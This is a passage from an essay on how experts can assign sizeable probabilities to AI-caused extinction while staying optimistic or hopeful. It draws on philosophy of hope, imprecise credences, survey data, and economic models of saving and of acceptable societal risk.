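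She also argues that probabilities can be useful for events with few precedents. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where she worked, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January 2022, then jumped to 70% on February 11. Some commentators confidently wrote during those weeks that Russia would not invade, but it did on February 24. This is a good reply to people who reject all probabilities for one-off events, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't do. Unlike forecasters of extinction, forecasters of the invasion could watch new evidence arrive from week to week and learned the answer within months.

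Hickman is right that a government can't avoid guessing, because a decision to leave AI alone also relies on a guess about how dangerous it is. That doesn't mean the government should treat a particular guess as a measurement. A number is useful for showing where two people disagree, but much less useful as a reason for anyone else to believe either of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), writing that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They compared the risk of AI catastrophically pursuing the wrong goals to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth before further measurements settled the question. Research might likewise show that the true risk from such AI is zero. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*,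 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still want policy to focus on resilience (society's ability to cope with harm) and do not appear to have withdrawn the objection to risk probabilities.

### A range instead of a number

Axios reports that inside AI labs, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Such a figure can come from averaging. Someone who thinks the real danger is equally likely to be almost nil or about 20% should say 10%, which is a precise credence however unsure they feel. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the higher possibility, so the person may still think it quite likely that there is hardly any danger.

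Some people may have no grounds for any particular probability, even 50%. The philosopher James Joyce argues in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) that they should not pretend to have a single number. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has good evidence for saying that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who knows nothing about how a coin is weighted may give the same figure without such evidence. Joyce would represent the second person's opinion as a set of probabilities, like a committee whose members each hold a precise view. The person believes only what every member agrees on. An expert might then say that the risk of extinction is between 1% and 30% and refuse to pick a single figure.

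Adam Elga disagrees, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), because he thinks such ranges lead to bad decisions. His argument uses a pair of bets, adapted here to this range. Suppose someone puts the chance that a little-studied volcano erupts this year at 1% to 30%. One bet loses $80 if it erupts and wins $15 if it doesn't. Another, offered immediately afterwards, wins $85 if it erupts and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the first looks good at 1% and bad at 30%, and the reverse is true of the second, so the range seems to permit refusing both and giving up a certain $5. Anyone with a precise probability would want at least one of the bets.

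Defenders of ranges can say that the person should consider the two bets together. Elga replies that once the first bet is no longer available, it doesn't affect what the person stands to win or lose, so it is strange for it to determine whether the second is worth taking. His argument counts against ranges as an ideal of rational belief, but it doesn't help an expert who can find no reason to prefer 5% to 15% and would have to make up a number to follow his advice.

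A range of estimates can settle some decisions and leave others open. Suppose a safety measure is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.1%, someone who estimates the chance at 1% to 30% should support the measure, because every figure in the range is high enough. At a threshold of 50%, they should oppose it. At 10%, they need some further rule to decide, because the threshold falls inside their range.

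One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to an article in Lawfare, many scholars of regulation think such caution may be justified when a new technology poses a more than trivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. But maximin gives no guidance when both options could end in extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI might itself raise the risk. They prefer policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible. A reader of their 2024 essay asked whether such policies shouldn't also have to do good if the danger is high.

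For someone whose range is 1% to 30%, the reader's question is more pressing. Even a 1% chance of extinction means more than 80 million deaths in expectation, so no figure in the range makes the danger negligible. A person who took the tournament's disagreements more seriously might lower the bottom of the range to 0.0001%. The expected toll at that end would be about 8,000 deaths, and the range would no longer settle whether most of the expensive precautions are worthwhile.

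## What optimism and hope claim

Premise (2) is that believing in a serious risk of catastrophe conflicts with optimism. People who call themselves optimists about AI can mean at least four things. They may think that good outcomes are likelier than bad ones, or that AI is a good bet once they weigh how good or bad each outcome would be. They may mean only that the prospects have improved, or they may just be cheerful people. A 10% chance of extinction is compatible with all four, though whether AI is a good bet at that risk depends on how bad extinction is.

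### Good odds and good bets

A hypothetical respondent divides 100% among the five outcomes in the 2023 survey of AI authors and also rates how good or bad each would be, with a neutral outcome at zero. The real survey did not ask for these ratings.

| Outcome | Probability | Rating | Probability times rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| On balance good | 35% | 20 | 7 |
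| Neutral | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 15% | −20 | −3 |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 10% | undecided | undecided |

This person gives good outcomes a total probability of 55% and bad ones 25%. That places them with the 68% of respondents whom Grace and colleagues counted as net optimists, and with the 48% of those optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The two judgments are compatible, just as a patient can believe an operation will probably succeed while knowing that it kills one patient in ten.

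Someone can be optimistic about the odds if they put the risk of catastrophe below 50%. Feynman's estimate of 43% narrowly qualifies if he counts every other outcome as good. At Shapira's 50%, good outcomes are at best as likely as catastrophe.

Whether AI is a good bet depends on the expected value, which is the sum of the last column. The first four outcomes contribute 24 points. A 10% chance of extinction subtracts a tenth of however bad the respondent thinks it is, so the total is positive as long as they rate it above −240, which is 2.4 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If they rated it at −1,000, the total would be −76, and the risk would have to fall below about 2.6% to make it positive (with the other four outcomes keeping their proportions). A respondent with that rating still gives good outcomes 55%, so they expect AI to turn out well but think nobody should be taking the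 chance.

If extinction is bad only because it cancels the future, rating it at −240 implies that an extremely good future is only about 1.4 times as valuable as an ordinary one. An ordinary future, the neutral point, is worth 240 more than extinction, and an extremely good one is worth 340 more. Someone who thinks an extremely good future would be twice as good as an ordinary one has to rate extinction at −100, and gets a positive total of 14.

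But many people think extinction is bad for other reasons too. More than eight billion people would die, most of them without having agreed to the risk, and someone who gives that enough weight could easily choose a rating below −240. Since Grace and colleagues did not ask for ratings, nobody knows how many of their net optimists also think AI is a good bet.

Even when the total is positive, waiting might be better than going ahead now. Suppose the respondent rates extinction at −100, and a delay would halve the risk to 5% without other drawbacks. The total would rise from 14 to about 20. Someone can therefore think AI is a good bet and still want to slow it down, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* may well do.

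Someone who thinks a good outcome is almost impossible can also be optimistic in expected-value terms, if they value that outcome highly enough. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer compares this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something unimaginably bad. The threat is almost certainly empty, but by a simple calculation, paying is still worthwhile if the threatened harm is large enough. Critics accuse people who work on AI safety of reasoning this way about doom. Speyer calls that a strawman, and adds that dwelling on how wonderful the future might be would be the same mistake if the odds of survival were minuscule.

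He also points out that a small probability can matter without an enormous value attached to it. By his figures, a short drive has about a 1 in 100 million chance of ending in a serious crash, yet wearing a seatbelt is still sensible. A 10% risk is ten million times as large. The respondent's 20% chance of an extremely good outcome is double the 10% risk, so neither the fear nor the optimism depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value.

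### Better than before, or just cheerful

Some optimism is about the direction of change. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" on another front, and that its new priority is public communication and policy. The qualifier "relatively speaking" matters because the institute can become more hopeful and still think doom very likely. Feynman also became more optimistic when his estimate fell from the 70s to 41%, a figure that would still horrify most people.

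Published AI researchers became less optimistic between 2016 and 2023. The median probability they gave to extremely good outcomes fell, though most still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

People also use "optimist" to compare one person with others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), an optimist may think a desired outcome is more likely than other people believe based on the evidence. Shapira called Feynman an optimist in roughly this sense, since guests on *Doom Debates* often give higher estimates of catastrophe. Feynman would have been a pessimist compared with the guests on a show about the economic benefits of AI.

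A cheerful temperament involves no claim about AI. Cheerful people may be in a better mood than their beliefs seem to warrant, which Yudkowsky and Soares criticize as a missing mood. But some people separate their mood from their estimates on purpose. landfish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts that the odds may be grim and writes, "I've detached my grimometer because it wasn't helping me." The phrase echoes an earlier essay in which Soares himself advised readers not to let their mood track how badly the world is going. Given that advice, a lack of visible grief is weak evidence that someone does not believe their own estimate. A lack of any effort to prevent the disaster would be stronger evidence.

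Premise (2) is therefore true only of some optimists. It is inconsistent to be certain that AI will turn out well while giving extinction a 10% chance, or to call AI a good bet when one's own ratings add up to a negative total. The survey's net optimists need not be making either mistake.

### Hoping at long odds

Being optimistic about the odds of an outcome requires thinking it more than 50% likely, but hoping for it does not. Philosophers usually start from what they call the standard account, in which hope combines a desire for something with a belief that it is possible. J. P. Day wrote in 1969 that people hope for something if they wish for it and think it has some degree of probability, "however small". A few years earlier, R. S. Downie had ruled out hoping for what is certain.

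On this account, almost everyone in the debate over AI can hope that humanity survives. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% leaves a one in 10,000 chance of survival, which is enough. A person also has to see some danger in order to hope, because someone who thought survival certain could look forward to it but not hope for it. Premise (2) is therefore backwards when applied to hope. Descartes held that hope and anxiety always accompany each other, and Seneca compared hope and fear to a prisoner and the escort handcuffed to him.

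A person can hope for something without that hope being reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether an outcome must be fairly probable for hope to be rational, and Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale are among those who think it must. A 90% chance of survival would meet any such requirement, but the one-in-10,000 chance that Yampolskiy gives might not.

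The best-known objection to the standard account is that it does not distinguish hope from despair. Imagine two researchers who both put the chance of extinction at 90% and want equally badly to prevent it. One hopes to find a solution, and the other has despaired. Their desires and beliefs are the same, so on the standard account both should be hoping. Ariel Meirav, who raised the objection in 2009, thinks the difference lies in how people see whatever the outcome depends on, such as nature or fate. The two researchers could differ, for example, because only the hopeful one sees the world's governments as basically well disposed. But people also hope to win lotteries without thinking that the draw is well disposed towards them.

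Luc Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, adds mental imagery as a condition, so that someone hopes for a thing if they want it, believe it might or might not happen, and spend time imagining what it would be like. He doubts that a Lana Del Rey fan is hoping to see her perform nearby if the fan would love to and knows that she might come, but hardly ever thinks about it. However, a despairing researcher may also picture a safe future constantly, which could be part of what makes the despair so painful. Andrew Chignell has suggested a variant that handles this case better. A hopeful researcher and a despairing one both think about survival, but the hopeful one dwells on the fact that it is possible, and the despairing one on how unlikely it is.

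Philip Pettit focuses more on how hope keeps people going. In his view, the hope that matters in hard circumstances means acting as if the desired outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening, whatever the person believes. He compares it to precaution, in which people act as if a feared outcome were coming. A researcher who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 90% might give up if they thought about the odds every morning. Acting as if the odds were better would protect their resolve.

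But Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people do not usually describe themselves this way. They take the chances as they are and consider them good enough to try. She argues that hope adds two judgments to the desire and the belief. The first is that the odds do not rule out hopeful activities, which include working toward the outcome, daydreaming about it and looking forward to it. The second is that being attracted to the outcome is a reason to do these things. The despairing researcher wants to prevent extinction just as much but does not treat that desire as a reason to keep trying.

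Martin's account fits the hopeful researcher best, because the researcher still treats the chance of survival as 10% in all their reasoning. It works less well for people who hope against their own judgment. Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale point out that someone can think their hope is unjustified and still be unable to give it up, and they see hope as closer to an emotion.

### Carrying on without hope

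A post by Yudkowsky is a harder test of these accounts. On April 1, 2022, he announced that his institute had a new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so low that doubling it would only be a change "from 0% to 0%", and he saw that people might struggle to stay motivated. He suggested that they aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Some readers wondered whether he meant it, since he posted it on April Fools' Day. landfish thinks most of it was serious, because Yudkowsky had said much the same on other days.

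He measured dignity in the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling adds one bit of dignity. Going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance of survival adds about one bit, as does going from 10% to about 18% or from 50% to about 67%. On this scale, people can see progress even when the percentage hardly moves. But the bits differ in value. With eight billion people alive, going from 0.1% to 0.2% would save about 8 million lives in expectation, while going from 50% to 67% would save about 1.3 billion.

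Taken literally, the measure also discourages gambling. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a desperate plan is equally likely to raise it to 0.3% or cut it to 0.01%. The plan raises the average chance to 0.155%, so someone who cares only about survival should try it. But success would add about 1.6 bits of dignity and failure would remove about 3.3, so someone who maximizes expected dignity should refuse. Yudkowsky does warn against wild schemes, but mainly because he expects them to fail.

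Yudkowsky also told readers not to get their hopes up, and not to focus their emotions on a goal they would probably not reach. Yet he wants humanity to survive and does not think it impossible, so on the standard account he hopes for it. On Bovens's account, he is advising people against hope, because he wants them to stop dwelling on survival. He also rejects what Pettit recommends, since he wants people to go on "mentally living in the world you think is reality". On Martin's account, he is a mixed case, because he does not see the tiny chance of success as a reason not to work on the problem, but sees no point in looking forward to success.

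People may keep working after they lose hope, so continued work does not show that they are hopeful. In the *Transcript* of a question session with the podcast *Bankless*, host Ryan Sean Adams asked Yudkowsky about a line that Adams attributed to a director of the institute, "We've given up hope, but not the fight." Yudkowsky replied, "what else is there to do?" He said that people without good ideas should pursue their mediocre ones until the world ends, because he could see nothing better to do. Unlike despair in the ordinary sense, this outlook did not give him a reason to stop.

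landfish recommends the same actions with a different attitude. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player can "play to their outs" by working out which unlikely draws would still win the game and planning for one of them. landfish finds this more motivating than a phrase that calls to mind terminally ill patients ending their lives, and likes to imagine a glorious future because it helps with getting up each morning. That is hope much as Bovens describes it, from someone who claims to have no illusions about the odds.

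Which attitude works better seems to depend on the person. landfish mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation suffered from Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure. But other readers liked the original post, and one said it persuaded them to work on alignment because they could no longer assume experts would solve the problem.

Commenters also objected that card players know which cards are left in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. Someone who pursues one of them could ruin others without noticing. A person who believed that only sabotage could slow AI down might do great harm while feeling hopeful. landfish replies that violent plans are mostly stupid and unlikely to work, and worries more that people will stop looking for good plans.

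### When hope becomes wishful belief

Hope becomes wishful belief when someone raises their estimate of how likely an outcome is because they want it to happen. Bovens thinks people can hope without doing this, but that hoping makes it harder to resist. He suggests two reasons. Someone who spends a lot of time picturing an outcome may start to confuse what they imagine with evidence. People also notice that hope sometimes helps, as when it gives them the confidence to jump a creek, and wrongly conclude that it always does, even when they hope for something they can't affect, such as sunshine at a picnic.

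An alignment researcher's hope is a little like the jumper's, because it may keep them working and so slightly improve the odds. Most other people's hopes about AI are more like the picnic example. Feynman's expectation that "somebody smarter than me will do the right thing" may be correct, but his hope doesn't make that more likely. Bovens also warns that hope can make people complacent. Someone who hopes a mark on their skin is harmless may put off seeing a doctor. Similarly, someone who hopes the AI companies will sort things out may never consider what happens if they don't.

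Researchers face a subtler temptation to assume whatever their own plan needs. Suppose a plan for safe AI works only if a technical method succeeds, companies adopt it and governments stop everyone else from racing ahead. If each step has a 30% chance given that the earlier ones succeeded, the plan has a 2.7% chance. It can still make sense to work on the technical method, since somebody has to. But a researcher who gets used to assuming the other two steps may start to think the plan has a 30% chance, which is more than ten times too high.

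One check on optimism is whether someone's estimate of doom responds to bad news as readily as to good. Feynman's estimate passes if, as he says, he has moved it in both directions. Someone whose estimate only falls should suspect wishful thinking, unless the news has been good every time.

Hope can also affect which risks people take. Bovens retells a story in which the economist Paul Samuelson offered his colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 on heads and lose them $100 on tails. One colleague refused a single toss but was willing to play a hundred. Each toss is worth $50 on average, and the chance of losing money over a hundred is less than 1 in 2,000. Bovens argues that people should accept good bets like this even one at a time, and that hope helps them do so by directing their attention to what they could win.

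His argument relies partly on the long run, in which a person who loses one good bet can make up for it on the next, but extinction would rule out any further bets. If humanity took ten separate gambles, each with a 10% chance of extinction, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving them all. Bovens thinks fear has the opposite role, which is to keep people out of bad bets. For the invented respondent, whether AI is a good bet depends on how bad extinction is, and hoping for the best doesn't answer that question.

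### Are people too optimistic in general?

If people are naturally too optimistic, the experts' everyday optimism might come from that bias and have little to do with AI. The classic evidence is a 1980 study by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, who asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to enjoy good things, such as owning a home, and less likely to suffer bad ones, such as a heart attack before age 40. A group's members cannot on average be safer than the group's average, so Weinstein concluded that many of the students were too optimistic.

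In a second study, Weinstein had students list the factors that affected their own chances and gave the lists to another group. That group became less optimistic, though they still rated their own prospects as better than other people's. Weinstein thought the bias came partly from noticing one's own advantages and forgetting that other people have them too.

Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that such results can appear even if nobody is biased. Suppose that 5 people in 100 will get an illness and that all 100 know who. The 95 who will stay healthy correctly say that their risk is below the average of 5%, and the other five correctly say that theirs is far above it. The differences cancel out, because 95 people are 5 points below average and 5 people are 95 points above. But studies of this kind often use a scale from −3 ("much less likely than average") to +3 ("much more likely").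 If the 95 choose −1 and the 5 choose +3, the mean is −0.8, and the group looks optimistic although everyone is right.

Small samples make this worse. More than a third of the time, a random sample of 20 people from a large population with the same rate of illness would include nobody who will get it. Harris and Hahn concluded that these artifacts cast doubt on whether people have a general optimistic bias about risk. They showed only that the usual method cannot establish the bias for rare misfortunes, so people may still have it.

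Neither finding applies directly to extinction, because it would kill everyone and nobody can think themselves safer from it than average. A general tendency to expect good things could still lower an expert's estimate. An estimate of 10% would then be too low, though consistent with optimism.

The research is more relevant to what people believe about their own employers. Goedecke describes researchers who justify racing to build superintelligence by saying they trust their own lab to build it more safely than its rivals would. Suppose there are five labs, four equally careful and one reckless. Staff at the four careful labs would be right to call their own safer than average, so widespread confidence would not prove a bias, much as Harris and Hahn argued. But if staff at all five believed their own lab was the safest, at least four groups would be wrong. The case for racing depends on this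 stronger belief, because a researcher at the second-safest lab should want the safest one to win.

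## What a given risk should change in a person's life

Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still be optimistic. This mostly answers the complaint about experts' attitude, but not the complaint about their conduct, which depends on premise (3), that someone who believed such numbers would live differently.

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how probabilities should guide choices. For each option, a person multiplies how good they think each possible outcome would be (its utility) by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

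Suppose someone is deciding whether to become a dentist or a teacher. They rate dentistry at 70 and teaching at 60 if the world continues, and both at zero if it soon ends. A 10% risk of extinction lowers the expected values to 63 and 54, and a 50% risk lowers them to 35 and 30. Both careers become less attractive as the risk rises, but the person should still become a dentist.

The danger can matter more when a choice requires a sacrifice now for a reward much later. Suppose training has a downside worth 5 points whatever happens and a benefit worth 20 points only if the world survives. It is worth doing unless the chance of extinction is above 75%. Someone whose estimate rises from 5% to 50% should therefore still train, but a rise to 80% should change their decision. An estimate of extinction risk can reverse a choice only if one option is better when the world survives and another is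 better when it ends, or if the options affect the risk.

### Saving for retirement

People who save give up something now for a reward they will never get if the world ends first. Converting each estimate into a yearly hazard rate helps show how much the risk should matter to them. The table is based on the assumption that this rate stays the same every year.

| Chance of extinction | Chance per year | A 35-year-old's chance of reaching 65 is multiplied by | Resulting chance |
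|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 86% |
| 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 0.96 | 83% |
| 25% by 2100 | 0.39% | 0.89 | 77% |
| 10% within a decade | 1.05% | 0.73 | 63% |
| 50% within a decade | 6.9% | 0.13 | 11% |

The 86% comes from *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), which calculates how long Americans would live if 2024 death rates continued. Of 97,329 people alive at 35, 84,133 would reach 65.

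In the same tables, a 35-year-old American has a 0.17% chance of dying within the year, slightly more than the yearly risk implied by a 10% chance of extinction by 2100. A 25% chance by 2100 implies a yearly risk that is the same as a 50-year-old American's ordinary risk of dying within the year. A 10% chance within a decade implies about the yearly risk that people face in their early sixties, and a 50% chance within a decade implies one a little higher than they face in their early eighties.

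People already live with differences this large in their chances of reaching old age. At 35, American women have a 90% chance of reaching 65, and men have an 83% chance. A 10% risk of extinction by 2100 would lower a person's chance of reaching 65 by less than that gap. If the risk were 10% every decade, an average 35-year-old American would have a 63% chance of reaching 65. American Indian and Alaska Native men have about the same chance, 64%, with only ordinary causes of death, and few people would consider it pointless for them to save for old age.

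Economists usually work out how much to save from an equation for how fast a person's spending should grow:

growth in spending per year = (interest rate − impatience − own risk of death − risk of extinction) ÷ γ

The number γ (gamma) measures how strongly the person prefers steady spending to spending that varies from year to year. Interest is a reason to wait, while impatience and the risk of dying first are reasons to spend now. For someone who cares only about themselves, the risk of extinction counts just like their own risk of death, as *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains, because either would stop them from enjoying what they had saved. (Parents may see a difference, since their children can inherit the money after an ordinary death.)

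If γ is 2, a 10% risk by 2100 lowers the optimal annual growth rate of spending by only 0.07 percentage points, while a 50% risk within a decade lowers it by about 3.5 points.

To turn this into an amount of saving, take a 35-year-old with steady pay until 65, no pension, and savings that must last until 90. The savings earn 3% a year above inflation, and without any risk of extinction this person would spend the same amount every year. The share of pay they should save at 35 is then:

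| Chance of extinction, at a constant yearly rate | γ = 2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| 10% by 2100 | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| 25% by 2100 | 23.6% | 20.7% |
| 10% within a decade | 18.5% | 10.1% |
| 50% within a decade | nothing until about age 46 | nothing until about age 53 |

A 10% risk by 2100 hardly changes how much a person should save. A 25% risk by 2100 lowers the amount modestly, and their bank statements probably wouldn't show either change clearly. A risk of 10% per decade makes a visible difference, especially for someone who doesn't mind uneven spending. At 50% per decade, the person should spend everything they earn for more than ten years and would borrow if they could.

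However, few experts expect a constant danger. Many think a catastrophe will happen in the next decade or two if it happens at all, and that people who survive the arrival of superintelligence will be fairly safe afterwards. If the whole 10% risk falls within the next decade and the danger then ends, the chance of reaching 65 is multiplied by 0.90 instead of 0.73, and the person with γ at 2 should save 23.3% of their pay instead of 18.5%. If the whole 50% falls within that decade, they should save about 3% at 35, rising to 31% by 45 if there has been no catastrophe. So Hubinger's estimate of "above 10%" within a decade justifies a fairly small change in saving if he thinks the danger will then be over, and a larger one if he doesn't.

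### Expecting to be rich

Experts who expect AI to go well also have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out that the prospect of great wealth discourages saving just as the risk of death does. People who expect to be very rich later have more use for their money now, while they are comparatively poor.

Expected pay growth can affect how much a person should save more than the risk of extinction does. If the 35-year-old in the example were certain that their pay would double at 45, they should save nothing until then, even with no risk of extinction. A 10% risk every decade alone would still leave them saving at least a tenth of their pay. An expert with no retirement savings may therefore be optimistic about AI, afraid of it, or both.

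But AI could also make an economy rich while making many workers poor. If machines do most jobs, people may have to live on what they own. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) builds on the work of Chow and colleagues by considering who would gain from the growth. If the gains go mainly to people who already own capital, anyone who expects such gains has a reason to save more now. In the forum thread *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, one contributor mentions people who recommend saving more than usual if advanced AI is close, and says the stock market has not yet priced it in.

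Expectations about AI can also affect how people invest their savings. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that ignores human extinction when valuing shares, because shares would pay nothing in that case. In the other cases, the household values money most when it is poor. Shares in AI companies can therefore act as insurance for someone who expects AI to take their job. Someone who buys them for this reason may be quite worried about AI, even though the purchase looks like a bet on its success.

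### How much one person can change

A risk also matters to a decision if the person can reduce it. The decision then depends on how much they can reduce it, which can be very little even when the risk is huge.

Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare reductions in risk with their cost. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US government agencies routinely use a value of about $10 million or more.

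Suppose someone spends years of evenings campaigning for AI safety and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If they value their own life at $10 million, that reduction is worth one cent to them personally. Its value is the same whether they think the total risk is 5% or 50%, unless a higher risk is also easier to reduce. A purely selfish person should therefore spend those evenings on something enjoyable instead, even if they believe the risk is 50%.

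A large risk that nobody can control can even weaken the reasons for preventing other disasters, which is the paradox that gives *The Paradox of Doom* its title. The more likely people think they are to die before some future date, the less they expect to gain from making the world safer after it. Someone who believes in a 50% risk every decade puts their chance of being alive in twenty years at 25%, leaving aside ordinary causes of death. They therefore have a quarter of the selfish interest they would otherwise have in preventing a disaster then.

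People who find the experts' calm strange often compare AI to a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, and ask who would get on it. Almost nobody should, because a traveler can avoid the whole risk by staying at the airport. If we value a life at $10 million, a 10% risk of death costs the traveler about $1 million, and few trips are worth that much.

A passenger who learns of the danger in midair has a different choice. They can't get off, and panicking won't help. If the crew already know about the problem, the passenger may as well watch a film. Most people are in a similar position with AI, because they can't escape the risk by moving somewhere else. The risk may also last for decades, and they have to eat, sleep and earn a living in the meantime.

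A passenger on a risky flight can reasonably watch a film, but a pilot who did so would be behaving very badly. Passengers may also be able to persuade the crew to land if they act together, even if none of them could do it alone. One of the main disagreements about AI is whether humanity can still avoid the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments can still stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Hinton thinks economic interests make AI unstoppable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, governments can still refuse a risk that no citizen can escape alone.

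People inside AI companies have more control over the risk than most people. They can find ways to make a system safer, warn colleagues about a dangerous one or refuse to work on it. One of them might be able to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times as much as the campaigner could. If the employee's life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth only $100 to them personally, so even someone with unusual influence has little selfish reason to act.

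The result changes once other people's lives count. Across the world's population, the campaigner's one-in-a-billion reduction in risk would save about eight lives in expectation, and the employee's 1-in-100,000 reduction would save more than 80,000. Most people would give up a few years of evenings to save eight strangers if they believed it would work. So having little influence excuses an expert from acting only if they care about almost nobody but themselves or can do even less than the campaigner.

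An action meant to reduce the chance of extinction may do harm, and nobody can measure a change of one in a billion in that chance. For example, a researcher who joins a company to make AI safer could end up making it more powerful. Experts who worry about the danger may therefore disagree about whether to take such a job, even if they agree about the risk and care equally about other people.

### What people would pay together

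Although one person has little selfish reason to pay for a reduction in risk, a whole country can have a strong one. At $10 million a life, Jones calculates, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. If the danger comes within ten or twenty years, people could spread the cost and pay 5% to 10% of their income each year. (The same method gives $1 million for a 10% chance of death, which is more than most people have. It works best for small risks.)

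Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. If the risk of extinction from AI is at least that high, a similar effort might be justified. Jones uses the Covid response only as a benchmark and does not claim it was the right size.

These amounts are worth paying only if the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending the country's entire output for one year would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even if nobody cares about future generations.

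Several of these numbers are assumptions, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending on safety averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the main example, the first dollar spent buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If spending were five times less effective, that dollar would buy 60 cents' worth, and the best level of spending would be zero, even though the danger would be just as great.

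These calculations assume that everyone pays. If one American pays a dollar alone, the three dollars' worth of safety is shared among about 340 million people, and the payer's share is worth less than a millionth of a cent. A selfish person who believes in the danger should therefore vote for a tax to reduce it but not donate any money. Premise (3) is more plausible for political views than for private life, since supporting such a tax takes very little effort.

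### How much risk a society should accept

Someone who believes AI poses a serious danger need not oppose it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones examined how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth.

In the simplest version of the model, AI makes everyone 10% richer each year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the US is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from using AI for another year is therefore equivalent to 6% of a year's consumption (1% times six). This is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using it.

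But as they get richer, they have more to lose. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss is also 10%, and they should stop. How soon this happens depends on γ, which here measures how quickly extra money loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so there is a limit to how much well-being money can bring.

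With γ at 1, people should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because the expected loss is 12% from the beginning.

In a second version, AI either kills everyone at once or is safe forever. The largest risk worth taking is then:

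| What AI brings if it doesn't kill everyone | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the ordinary death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people soon reach the limit of what money can do for them. Longer lives have no such limit, so they can justify a larger risk. Halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2, someone who puts the risk at 10% should oppose AI if it will only make people richer, but support it if it will also halve the death rate.

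Giving more weight to future generations sharpens this contrast. With unlimited wealth and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. Jones uses these models to show which assumptions matter and does not present them as a verdict on AI.

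Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious. In their main case, where γ is 1.5, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, even though AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The limit is 45% if γ is 1 and about 0.001% if γ is 2.

For γ at 2, that last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%. Most of the difference comes from different assumptions about how much people already have to lose. Jones chose a value of life that matches what US agencies use. Growiec and Prettner measure well-being from the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results correspond to people today consuming about 47,000 times that minimum. On that scale, people are already so close to the limit of well-being that growth can add almost nothing. In their main case, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared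 with Jones's six. Replacing their figure with Jones's and keeping everything else the same would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

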